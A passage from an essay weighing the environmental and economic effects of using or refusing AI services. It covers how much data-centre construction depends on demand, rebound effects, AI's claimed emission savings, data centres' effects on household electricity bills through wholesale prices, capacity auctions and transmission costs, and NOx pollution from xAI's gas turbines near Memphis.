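If Bowman is right that investors and lenders sustain the industry, the fraction is effectively zero. Bowman thinks the industry would keep all its present power even if everyone on Earth boycotted it. The 2026 figures support the claim about investors and lenders. Five technology companies invested over $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts a 75% rise in 2026, to around $700 billion. The IEA adds that the companies can no longer fund these sums from their own balance sheets.

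But the major model providers reported a fivefold increase in revenue over the past year and three times as many active users. Growth alone doesn't show that users pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the build-out needs $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 to be profitable, more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Bowman is therefore right that users' payments don't yet finance the construction, but use can still affect it because investors lend against revenue they expect later.

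Profits from older businesses also fund much of the investment. Advertising is the main source of revenue for Google and Meta, so someone who gives up Gemini but keeps using Google's search engine still helps pay for Google's data centres.

Companies decide what to build using forecasts of demand several years ahead, and one user's behaviour is too small to show up in them. BloombergNEF's forecast changed by 88 GW in seven months. AI Now Institute argues that the numbers behind such plans are inflated, because utilities gain from predicting growth and developers request the same power from several utilities but will take it from only one. If so, current construction depends even less on current use.

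The scarcity of computing is a stronger reason to think the fraction is low now. Smith and colleagues report that chip factories can't make enough dies, the pieces of silicon inside each processor, to meet demand. The IEA describes a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Developers also wait years for gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. As long as factories sell every chip they can make, a person who uses less computing frees it for another customer or for training a new model, and the number of chips stays the same. The supply elasticity in the formula is then close to zero.

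Free users cost the company money. Bowman, who has free access to some professional models through a university, counts the cost to the industry as "a small bonus" of using them. On that reasoning, a free user who leaves saves the company money that it can spend on more chips, so refusal could even increase what gets built. This would happen only if companies got nothing in return for free accounts, and they evidently think they get something.

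### Users as evidence and as examples

Free users give companies usage figures to show investors. The IEA cites the threefold rise in active users as a sign of rapidly growing demand, and a fund manager deciding whether to buy a data-centre company's bonds could reasonably do the same. In an addendum published after the essay, Bowman concedes that merely using the services may be wrong because it supplies usage statistics that support further investment, and calls this argument "pretty compelling". That argument is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that a worldwide boycott would not reduce the industry's power.

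How much people use AI services matters more now that companies rely on capital markets to pay for data centres. The IEA expects the pace of construction to depend partly on how much investors think they will earn from data centres and AI. Microsoft has already pulled back from several projects, according to AI Now Institute. If use stopped growing, lenders would have much less reason to finance the sites planned for 2029 or 2030, though those already under construction would probably open.

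Capacity is also shifting towards inference, the work that users ask for. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use about 20% in 2030, with inference using the rest. Companies build enough inference capacity to meet peak demand, so forgoing an agent's work at the busiest time of day should do more to limit construction than forgoing it at three in the morning, when the servers have capacity to spare.

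However, use can grow to some extent without new construction. In one of Smith and colleagues' scenarios, busier servers that draw more power when idle raise American data-centre electricity use in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh without any additional equipment. The scenario assumes that the equipment stays constant, so it isn't evidence of what companies would do, but it does show how much extra inference existing machines could absorb before anyone had to build more.

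Refusal may also spread. Bowman thinks that refusing to engage can start conversations and change minds, and that this probably matters more than withholding a few dollars a month. If each refuser leads an average of 0.2 other people to refuse, each of those leads another 0.2, and so on, the total effect is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times that of the original refusal. If the average is 0.5, the total is twice the original. If it is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, which would mean that refusal reaches everyone.

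If refusal were spreading that fast, any single refuser could claim less credit, because the idea would almost certainly reach the same people through somebody else. People also imitate colleagues and classmates who use AI. A preachy refuser can put others off refusing, just as a colleague who seems unable to write an email without a chatbot can put them off AI.

No study has measured these effects for AI. Imitation may have contributed to the growing environmental concern that Stephenson and Armstrong found among British undergraduates. But nearly all of those students still used AI, so if refusal is spreading, it is spreading slowly. A multiplier of 1.25 or even 2 would make little difference for a chat user in the table, where the numbers are in the tens or hundreds of millions.

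The evidence suggests that, until the chip and memory shortages ease, total computing use falls by around 0.1 units or less for each unit a person gives up, because another buyer is very likely to take the freed computing. After that, companies can adjust how much they build, and 0.5 becomes a reasonable guess, though 0.2 or 0.8 would be hard to rule out. At either 0.1 or 0.5, a chat user's refusal has little effect on construction. For someone who runs agents all day, 0.5 would avoid about 550 kWh a year, or about 185 kg of carbon dioxide at the American grid average.

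### The rebound effect

Efficiency gains have not so far reduced the electricity use that refusers object to. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, even though the IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than any other improvement in the history of energy. If every task had become ten times as efficient, the data centres would have had to do 15 times as much of the same work to use that much electricity. A threefold rise in users explains part of that increase, and the rest would come from heavier use by each person, longer reasoning, agents and training.

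When something needs less of a resource, it usually becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. Economists call this a rebound effect. If an improvement should save 100 units of energy but extra use consumes 60 of them, the rebound is 60%. When the rebound exceeds 100%, total consumption rises. This is called Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

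Luccioni and colleagues distinguish several kinds of rebound from AI. In direct rebound, people use more of whatever became more efficient. For example, Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although each generation does more computing per unit of energy. Indirect rebound shifts spending elsewhere, as when people buy a new phone to run AI features. In time rebound, a person saves an hour with AI and spends it on something that may use more energy than the original chore.

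*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) explains that efficiency gains lead to direct rebound only if demand is elastic. Demand for chat may be fairly inelastic, because people can read only so much. Reasoning models have no such limit, since they can use almost any amount of computing to try for a better answer. The paper predicts that even hardware ten times as efficient and software a thousand times as efficient would mostly lead to deeper reasoning and wider use.

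A reader's comment on Masley, in *Jevons' Paradox*, objects that electricity is only about 10% of the cost of computing, so halving electricity use would lower the price by about 5%, too little to cause much extra use. This objection works well for improvements in cooling, but less well for better software and chips, which also lower the other 90% of the cost by reducing the number of processors needed for each task.

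Refusing to use a service can cause a rebound, somewhat as an efficiency gain does, because it frees computing for others. The fraction in the capacity formula is the part of that freed computing that others don't use. Masley cites a review by Brockway and colleagues that found a median rebound of 50% to 60% for energy efficiency across whole economies. The same rebound from refusal would give a fraction of 0.4 to 0.5. The comparison is loose, because an efficiency gain makes AI cheaper to run for everyone and a refusal doesn't, but it gives some support to 0.5 as a long-run guess.

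Refusing can also have a rebound effect. Someone who cancels a $20 subscription and puts the money towards a flight may well cause more emissions than their chatbot use did.

### What people would do instead

The marginal effect of refusing AI also depends on what a person does instead. Masley extends the argument about reading time by noting that someone busy with chatbot replies isn't driving or wearing out their possessions. He includes the water needed to make the sneakers that a walker wears down. He infers that chatbots often reduce emissions and that a boycott would raise them. He writes in *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?* that the total cost of a prompt "might actually be a negative number".

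The argument compares emissions from chatting with the average American's emissions, about 2 kg of carbon dioxide an hour. But much of that comes from heating, refrigeration, food and goods already bought, and it continues while the person chats. Masley likens chatting to a cheap way of spending the day, but a person still owes rent however little they spend that day. The comparison should count only the emissions from whatever activity chatting replaces. The argument therefore confuses the emissions attributed to the rest of a person's day with marginal emissions, which are those that change when the person chats.

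Chatbot use could lower emissions overall if it replaced even a little driving. A prompt that uses 0.3 Wh emits about 0.1 grams of carbon dioxide on the American grid, and a typical petrol car emits roughly 400 grams a mile. One avoided mile would therefore offset about 4,000 prompts, but one extra mile, perhaps to a restaurant the chatbot recommended, would emit as much as all of them. Often the alternative to a prompt is a web search, a book or a question to a colleague, and the difference in emissions is close to zero. Without evidence of what chat users would otherwise do, Masley's claim that a boycott would raise emissions is only a possibility.

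The claim is weaker for AI agents. A person can set an agent to work and then go for a drive, so the agent's electricity use adds to the energy used by whatever they do next.

### Whether AI cuts emissions elsewhere

Masley's broader reply to worries about rebound is that a product's growing emissions can be outweighed by the emissions it prevents. Making solar panels causes more emissions in total than it used to, because panels became cheap and people bought more of them, but each panel prevents far more emissions than it causes, so this growth is good for the climate. In *Jevons’ Paradox*, Masley applies the same test to AI and leans towards thinking that it will also prevent more emissions than it causes. Among the forecasts he cites, the IEA estimated in 2025 that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by about 5% in 2035, and the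 Grantham Research Institute and the firm Systemiq estimated savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year. Either reduction would far exceed the emissions of data centres.

In its 2026 report, the IEA estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy use, if companies overcome the barriers to adoption. It also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%, which might cancel the savings.

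He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, reach a less hopeful result for the United States. They modelled how AI would change energy use in commercial buildings, industry and transport, leaving out data centres. The core of the model is

change in energy use = energy exposed to AI × [(1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + growth in activity) − 1]

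with any demand from entirely new services added on top. If AI lets a factory use 20% less energy per item, output has to grow by only 25% to wipe out the saving, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. He and colleagues found that at full adoption commercial buildings would save the equivalent of about 65 TWh a year, while industry would use about 370 TWh more and transport about 330 TWh more. The net increase is more than three times what American data centres used in 2023.

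That result depends on how much output rises when production and freight become cheaper. No estimates of this exist for AI, so the researchers used figures from other technologies, including self-driving cars and ride-hailing. Their 90% range for the net increase runs from about 150 to 1,200 TWh. A net increase is plausible, but its estimated size is little more than an informed guess.

Studies of individual companies are more favourable. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a research review, found that 42% of studies of particular applications report that AI improved firms' environmental performance. Many of these studies measured AI adoption only indirectly, and a factory that uses less energy per item may still produce more items. The review found little research on economy-wide effects, and most of it was conceptual.

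AI can also make polluting industries more productive. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) describes how AI lowers the cost of extracting oil and gas and of finding minerals on the seabed. One Microsoft contract with ExxonMobil was meant to raise production by 50,000 barrels a day. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate by Microsoft employees that this contract could add emissions equal to as much as 640% of the carbon Microsoft aimed to remove in a year.

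The benefits people cite for AI seldom come from the services that refusers avoid. Joshi collected prominent claims that AI helps the climate and sorted them by the type of AI and the evidence behind them. Most concerned older, more specialised systems, such as image classifiers, which use much less energy than chatbots. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. Joshi found no case in which a consumer tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

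Joshi wrote the review for groups that campaign against fossil fuels, and it examined people's claims about the tools instead of measuring what the tools do. Small cuts spread across millions of users, such as a better-insulated loft or a cancelled trip, would be hard to verify, and so would small increases. Joshi's distinction still matters for someone refusing to use these services. Google Maps' fuel-saving routes, which cut emissions by an average of 3.4% according to research based on Google's own data, don't depend on anyone using Gemini. Giving up chatbots doesn't hold back the software that balances a power grid or finds methane leaks, so the savings from those systems are not a reason to keep using chatbots.

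## How data centres affect their neighbours' electricity bills

American households paid an average of 18.31 cents per kWh in July 2026, 4.9% more than a year earlier, according to preliminary government figures in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At that price, a household that uses 11,000 kWh a year pays about $2,000. Data centres have caused some of the recent rise, though their effect varies widely by region, and in some places they may have lowered rates. Households whose bills rise because of a data centre don't always live near it, since a utility usually charges the same rates across a wide territory (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026).

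### The wholesale price of power

In much of the United States, utilities buy power in wholesale markets. The grid operator runs the cheapest power plants first, adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand, and pays every plant the price of the last one added. Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts (MW), and one plant can supply exactly that much at $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A new data centre needs another 20 MW, which has to come from a plant that charges $50. The price rises to $50 for everybody, so the town's existing customers pay $2,000 an hour more than before, although the plant that serves them burns no extra fuel.

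All of that $2,000 goes to the owner of the cheap plant. The data centre pays another $1,000 an hour, which covers the cost of running the more expensive plant. Economists call the cheap plant *inframarginal*, because it would have run at the lower price anyway. They call its extra income a transfer, because the owner gains what customers lose. In this example, two-thirds of the extra money paid to generators is a transfer. For real data centres the proportion is roughly half, according to *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor.

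Bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices. FOX 10 Phoenix's *One monthly bill Americans can’t avoid is quietly surging* reports the Dallas researchers' estimate that energy makes up about half of a typical retail price. Most of the rest pays for the network. A 10% rise in the wholesale price would therefore add about 5% to a bill if the utility passed on the full increase.

Data centres that generate their own power can still affect other people's bills. In *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, Rissman and Gimon (2026) argue that running data centres off-grid on natural gas will raise costs for homes and businesses. On-site generators compete for gas with ordinary power stations and with the many homes that use it for heating.

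### Paying power plants to be available

Some grid operators also pay plants to be ready to run in a future year, however much they actually run. PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid for about 65 million people from New Jersey to Virginia and in parts of Illinois, sets these capacity payments by auction. It forecasts the year's highest demand, adds a reserve, and accepts offers from plants until it has enough capacity.

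For the year beginning in June 2024, the auction price was $28.92 per megawatt per day. The website Live in the Future lists the next three prices as $269.92, $329.17 and $333.44. The last two hit a cap set by federal regulators, and even at that price, PJM bought about 6,600 MW less than it wanted in the most recent of these auctions.

PJM's independent market monitor attributes $23.1 billion, or 49%, of the $47.2 billion cost of those three auctions to data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026). The three auction prices average about $113 per kilowatt per year. A household that draws 2 kilowatts at the grid's busiest time would pay about $227 a year for capacity if its supplier passed on the full cost. Data centres would account for $111 of that, or between 5% and 6% of a $2,000 annual bill.

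Households are partly paying for data centres that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, concludes that proposed data centres have already raised prices in PJM's region. If the AI Now Institute is right that developers request power for the same data centre from several utilities, households are also paying to reserve power plants for data centres that will never open. High capacity prices should eventually attract new power plants, but companies building them wait years for turbines, so most of the money now goes to existing plants.

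### New lines and substations

Most customers have only one set of wires to choose from, so a regulator, rather than a market, controls what the utility can charge for its network. The regulator lets the utility recover what it spends on lines and substations, plus a profit, and divides the total among groups of customers such as households, shops and factories. Each group's share often depends on how much electricity it uses at the busiest hours. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that large data centres make little use of low-voltage local lines, so the costs shifted to other customers are mainly those of shared transmission and generation. When a data centre needs upgrades that are large compared with the existing network, the shared total grows and customers who didn't need the upgrades pay more.

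Customers already pay for some of these upgrades. Consumers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission to serve data centres, according to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen reported by Common Dreams. In June 2026 the utility FirstEnergy asked federal regulators to have data centres pay for the upgrades needed to connect them. All customers in the surrounding zone currently share that cost. Developments Today's *FirstEnergy's Proposal to FERC* traces the idea to gas pipelines, where the company requesting extra capacity has paid for it for over 25 years.

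*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) compares the effects of higher wholesale power prices and new transmission lines on household electricity costs. It models Texas with 371 announced data-centre projects added, totalling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, households pay 1.64 cents more per kWh, or about $180 more a year for a household using 11,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%.

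Letting developers build gas plants near the data centres would cut the rise to 0.92 cents and save the household about $80 a year. If data centres paid no share of transmission costs, the rise would be 1.87 cents, which would add about $25 a year to the household's bill compared with the main case. In this model, the location of new generation therefore affects bills more than how regulators divide transmission costs. The estimates are based on all the announced projects going ahead, so the actual increase may well be smaller.

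### When a large customer lowers bills

A new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everybody else, because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 billion kWh, so the network costs 10 cents per kWh. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kWh. If serving it adds $100 million a year in equipment costs, the network cost falls to 9.2 cents per kWh ($1.1 billion ÷ 12 billion). If it adds $300 million, the cost rises to 10.8 cents. The break-even point is $200 million, or 10 cents for each kWh the data centre buys. The added cost is likely to be below that point if the utility has spare capacity, and above it if the utility has run out.

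Until recently, national figures suggested that most American utilities were below it. EPRI found that a doubling of data-centre capacity between 2019 and 2024 led to a 4% drop in home electricity prices, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that growth in demand was associated with lower rates, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. But *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, notes that PJM's region was an exception.

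Part of this association may exist because companies look for cheap power. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) observes that states where prices stayed relatively low gained more data centres. Past price trends may also not continue, because grids now have less spare capacity. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy with support from Google's charitable arm, finds that prices rose roughly in line with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and faster than inflation in 2025. It attributes this to several regional causes, only one of which was growing demand. Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, cites a Berkeley Lab estimate that retail prices rose 2.5% more than inflation in 2025.

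### Four estimates from 2026

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined American utility data from 2010 to 2024. They estimated that the arrival of data centres raised residential electricity prices by 2.1%, and prices for all retail customers by an average of 2.7%. According to EconoTimes, the effect reached 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, was smaller at publicly owned ones and did not appear at cooperatives. It was larger in states that had deregulated power generation.

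The MIT results offer some support to two writers who blame the electricity system more than the data centres. The economist Edgardo Sepulveda, in Jacobin's *Deregulation, Not Data Centers, Broke the Grid* (2026), argues that the grid absorbed loads this large for 50 years while real prices fell, until governments deregulated the markets. Farrell's *Are Data Centers to Blame for Rising Electricity Prices?* (2026) blames the monopoly utilities. However, a study by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt at the University of Southern California found almost the opposite pattern. Doubling a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with a 0.62% rise in residential prices, mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities, with no statistically significant effect at investor-owned ones. It is therefore hard to say which kind of utility protects households best.

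Kay and colleagues modelled wholesale electricity markets across the continental United States, working out hour by hour which plants could meet demand most cheaply. According to their estimates, reported by EconoTimes in October 2026, data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and 15% in Northern Virginia by 2025, and the national effect would reach 12.3% by 2028 in the preferred case. An earlier version of the paper put the effect so far at only 3% to 5%, so the results depend a good deal on the model's inputs. This kind of model also leaves out capacity auctions and the cost of new power lines.

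Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine studied retail prices at 42 utilities serving 385 data centres. They compared actual prices between 2020 and 2025 with an estimate of what prices would have been without the new data-centre capacity. They found that this capacity raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh, or 4% of the total residential increase over the period, and industrial prices by $5.40 per MWh, or 15% of the industrial increase (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). Netessine attributes most of the rise in household prices to more expensive gas, an ageing grid, wildfires and storms. The researchers took no funding from the companies involved, though Netessine was a visiting scholar at Amazon until April 2026.

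In *Nature Energy*, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You analysed demand and construction on four American grids between 2020 and 2025, using records of about 4,000 built and planned data centres. In 2025, data-centre growth accounted for $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs on those grids. Data centres paid $3.12 billion (38%), and residents paid most of the remaining $5.13 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Fengqi You blames formulas that allocate costs according to past consumption, since a data centre that hasn't opened yet has none.

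The table converts these results into a rough yearly cost for a household that uses 11,000 kWh at the national average price. The conversion for wholesale prices assumes that energy is half of the bill and that utilities pass on the whole increase.

| Study | What it measures | Result | Cost per household per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Residential prices, 2010–2024 | 2.1% higher | About $40 |
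| Kay and colleagues | Wholesale prices by 2025 | 6.9% higher nationally, 15% in Northern Virginia | About $65 nationally, $130 in Northern Virginia |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine | Residential prices at 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | $1.70 per MWh higher | About $19 |
| Feng and You | Who paid for infrastructure on four grids in 2025 | Data centres paid 38% of $8.25 billion | About $40 if every American household shared the rest |

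MIT's 2.1% implies roughly twice the cost that Rana, Kaps and Netessine's 4% does. The 2.1% is a change in the whole price, while the 4% is a share of the increase in prices and amounts to $1.70 per MWh, or about 1% of the price.

MIT's data end in 2024, before PJM's much higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025, and Rana, Kaps and Netessine could have captured at most a few months of those prices. These low estimates therefore come mainly from years when grids had capacity to spare, so they are of little use for predicting a household's bill in Ohio or Virginia in 2027.

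National averages also hide regional differences. Feng and You found an effect on wholesale prices of 15% in Virginia, which matches Kay and colleagues' estimate, and nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. They found no clear change in New York, which has fewer data centres. The two studies conflict on California, where Feng and You put the effect in the southern Bay Area at almost 20%, while Kay and colleagues found little effect in most of the state. Congestion near data centres may explain a little of this. Energy Analytics' *Don't blame the data centers*, a think tank's summary of research by Ryu and Hiatt, reports that the arrival of data centres raised local congestion costs in California by $1.45 to $2.30 per MWh, which is far less than 20% of a normal wholesale price.

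Feng and You's main result concerns a different question from the other three. A data centre could underpay for a new line and still lower other customers' rates if it paid enough towards the existing network.

### Who pays the most

Feng and You found that lower-income and rural households bear a disproportionate share of the costs, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). The choice of sites doesn't seem to explain this, since Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber find that data centres are not systematically located in communities with lower incomes or more poverty. Feng and You found that costs can spread far from the sites, with residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio helping to pay for upgrades linked to data centres in Virginia. The same increase also takes a larger share of a poor household's income. An extra $111 a year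 is about 0.6% of an income of $20,000 and 0.1% of an income of $100,000, and people who already limit their heating have little left to cut.

Households have less influence than data-centre companies over how regulators divide the costs. A University of Florida commentary says that utilities, factories, shops and data centres each submit proposals to the regulator, and that data-centre companies can afford experts in cost allocation. Some states have an official who represents consumers. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How AI growth can hyper scale energy equity and affordability* says rate-setting is so opaque that it is hard to tell how much households are overpaying.

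Secrecy also makes it harder to catch a utility giving a large customer a discount at other customers' expense. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, argue that utilities compete for technology companies with such discounts. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) describes a lawsuit in the Carolinas which revealed that Duke Energy had offered cheap power to one of its largest customers and planned to recover $325 million from ratepayers. Martin thinks the same thing probably happens with data centres. The Duke case makes this plausible but doesn't show how common the practice is.

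### Special tariffs and company pledges

Regulators can reduce cost shifting by putting very large customers on a separate tariff, a utility's schedule of prices and terms. Many of these tariffs include a minimum bill. For example, a data centre that reserves 100 MW might have to pay for at least 80 MW, even if it uses only 40 MW. Other customers then don't have to cover most of the cost of the equipment it leaves idle.

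These contracts protect other customers only while the data-centre company honours them. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that Dominion Energy, which serves more data centres than any other American utility, has told its regulator that such tariffs can't remove the risk of a customer walking away. If one did, other customers or Dominion's shareholders would pay the remaining costs. E3 (2026), which studied Dominion's new tariff for large customers, is more optimistic. It concludes that data centres can help to hold rates down if the tariff manages this risk and the power system can cope with the demand. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem has proposed discouraging speculative requests before construction begins by charging 2.5% to 7.5% of an average data-centre project's cost to secure a connection, according to the LSE.

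Tariff design can make a large difference to how a data centre affects its neighbours' bills. A report by the consultancy Brattle finds that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by up to 6% or raise them by up to 9% (discussed in Roberts, 2026, *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*). Regulators control most of the factors that determine which happens. According to the New Jersey State Policy Lab, the Virginia legislature's auditor warned in 2024 that data centres could push up future household bills if rate design does not change.

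But dividing network costs fairly doesn't stop the price of power itself from rising. *Bidding Against Bezos*, by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, objects that special rates don't address the root cause of rising prices. Building power plants near data centres would do more to address that cause. Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang (2026), in *The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers*, find that such investment can offset the effect on other customers' prices, but only at great expense.

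In February 2026, President Trump announced that Meta, Google, OpenAI and other large technology firms had pledged to pay more of these costs. In July the White House opened this Ratepayer Protection Pledge to governors, utilities and data-centre developers. More than 300 organisations have joined, and the White House says signatories account for about 80% of the electricity supplied to homes and businesses. That figure reflects how many utilities signed, not the share of extra costs that data centres have agreed to cover.

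The pledge is voluntary, which Harvard's Belfer Center says may limit compliance. Legislation hasn't gone much further. HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks* reports that a House of Representatives committee voted 52–0 in July for a bill that would require state regulators only to consider ways of making data centres cover their own costs.

Microsoft says it will seek utility rates that cover both its data centres' power and the infrastructure they need. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to cover any increases in consumers' electricity prices tied to them. Anthropic's promise is broader but harder to check, because someone has to estimate what prices would have been without the data centres, and the studies above disagree about that by a factor of three or more.

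Neither company's announcement includes household bills from before and after. The closest evidence of results comes from Rana, Kaps and Netessine, who found that large technology companies' own data centres caused no discernible price increase, while colocation centres, which rent space to other businesses, raised prices. But their data stop in 2025, before the White House pledge, so the pledge can't explain the difference. Technology companies can also rent colocation space, so their customers' requests may run in the kind of building that raised prices.

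### When a higher bill is unfair

Every buyer of electricity, whether a family with a new electric car or a hospital with a new wing, raises the price a little for everyone else. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a cost that a buyer imposes on other people only by changing a market price. Ordinarily it wrongs nobody, because people have no general right to keep paying the same price, and a rule against raising prices would forbid most new purchases. Existing customers also have no special claim to the cheapest power, because their own demand at busy times helps to set the price.

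Cost shifting is harder to defend because it makes a household pay for equipment that someone else needed. The household cannot switch to another network and gets nothing more for its money. In OneStop ESG's coverage of a ruling by Virginia's regulator, Peter Anderson of the nonprofit Appalachian Voices says that residential customers "should not be subsidising these wealthy companies".

Economists have a test for whether one customer subsidises another. Suppose a power line for households alone would cost $100 million, a line for a data centre alone would cost $70 million, and one line big enough for both would cost $130 million. Adding the data centre to the households' line therefore costs $30 million. Households subsidise the data centre if it pays less than that, and it subsidises them if it pays more than the $70 million its own line would have cost. Any payment in between leaves both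 sides at least as well off as with separate lines, and people can reasonably disagree about which payment is fairest.

Feng and You's 62% is therefore unfair only to the extent that households paid for capacity they would not have needed without data centres. Their study links the spending to data-centre growth, which makes a subsidy likely, but some of the new lines may also serve other customers. Australian regulators face the same difficulty with Sydney Ring South, a transmission project. According to *Who pays for the grid*, a briefing by the law firm Mallesons, demand from data centres will bring the project forward by three years at an extra cost of $1 billion. It seems fair to charge data centres that extra cost, but not the cost of the whole project, since Sydney would have built it eventually. Dividing the $1 billion among individual data centres will take further work.

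PJM's capacity payments have features of both outbidding and cost shifting. An auction sets the price, and much of the increase goes to existing plants. But PJM uses its own forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy, and households can't decline to pay for it. If a developer's speculative request raises the forecast, households pay for capacity to meet demand that may never exist, which is closer to cost shifting. A developer who makes the request without putting down a deposit takes little of the risk.

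A transfer of money from customers to power plant owners cancels out in society's total gains and losses, but it can still be unjust, because electricity is a necessity and many of the households that lose money are poor. A government could help with bills or tax windfall profits without treating the new buyer as a wrongdoer. The buyer's size makes some difference, though, because a company planning a gigawatt of data centres can commission a study that estimates the effect on bills in advance, while a family with an electric car can't know that its purchase will change anyone's bill. That is a reason for such companies to offer compensation even when they have paid for all their own equipment.

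Objecting to AI because it raises other people's electricity bills is most convincing where data centres pay less than the costs they add to the network. If they pay their full share, the remaining objection is that their demand raises the price of power. Heat pumps also raise that price, so the objection would have to rest on how much electricity data centres buy or what they use it for.

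## Air pollution, water, noise and money in the places that host data centres

A data centre can raise electricity bills across several states, but its noise, water use and worst exhaust affect a much smaller area. These local effects vary widely between sites. Many data centres use no more water than a large office building and burn diesel only during generator tests and power cuts. Others draw a quarter of a town's water or run on gas turbines with no pollution controls.

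### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Some companies avoid the long wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has done this twice. At its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, it ran more than 30 gas turbines without air permits. County officials maintained that the turbines didn't need permits, then permitted 15 in July 2025, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It had 27 by the end of 2025 and 69 by August 2026.

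Burning gas at high temperature produces nitrogen oxides (NOx). One of them, nitrogen dioxide, harms the lungs, and NOx also helps form ozone and fine particles. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most NOx by mixing ammonia into the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* that only 14 of the 69 turbines had SCR in late July.

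The legal dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer is "mobile". Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that such turbines needed no permit if each stayed for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued in April 2026, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the first 27 turbines could emit over 1,700 tons of NOx a year. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in late October that the plant is not a mobile source and let the case continue. The court has not yet decided whether xAI is liable, and the company argues that it relied on the regulator's advice.

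Two satellites recorded a rise in nitrogen dioxide around xAI's gas turbines. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center created a cross-state*, compared hourly readings from 2026 with readings for the same hours and dates in the two previous years. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines was about 50% higher than in those years, the most unusual increase among 656 US urban locations. The increase extended downwind and grew as xAI added turbines. Two nearby power stations could not account for it. About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, and it has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor.

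Estimates of how much the turbines emit differ by a factor of four. Gauld and colleagues measured the plume by satellite and estimated average emissions of 870 kg of NOx per hour since February 2026. This figure includes a 1.78-fold correction, because their method underestimated emissions at seven power stations with meters in their chimneys. It is about 19 times what Mississippi's permit allows for the 41 permanent turbines, all with SCR, that xAI plans to build at the site. Qiang and colleagues instead added up the expected emissions of each turbine and got 216 kg per hour, nearly five times the permitted rate for the permanent plant. Gas deliveries to the site imply 181 to 309 kg per hour, which favours the lower estimate unless the turbines emitted much more NOx per unit of gas than similar models do in tests.

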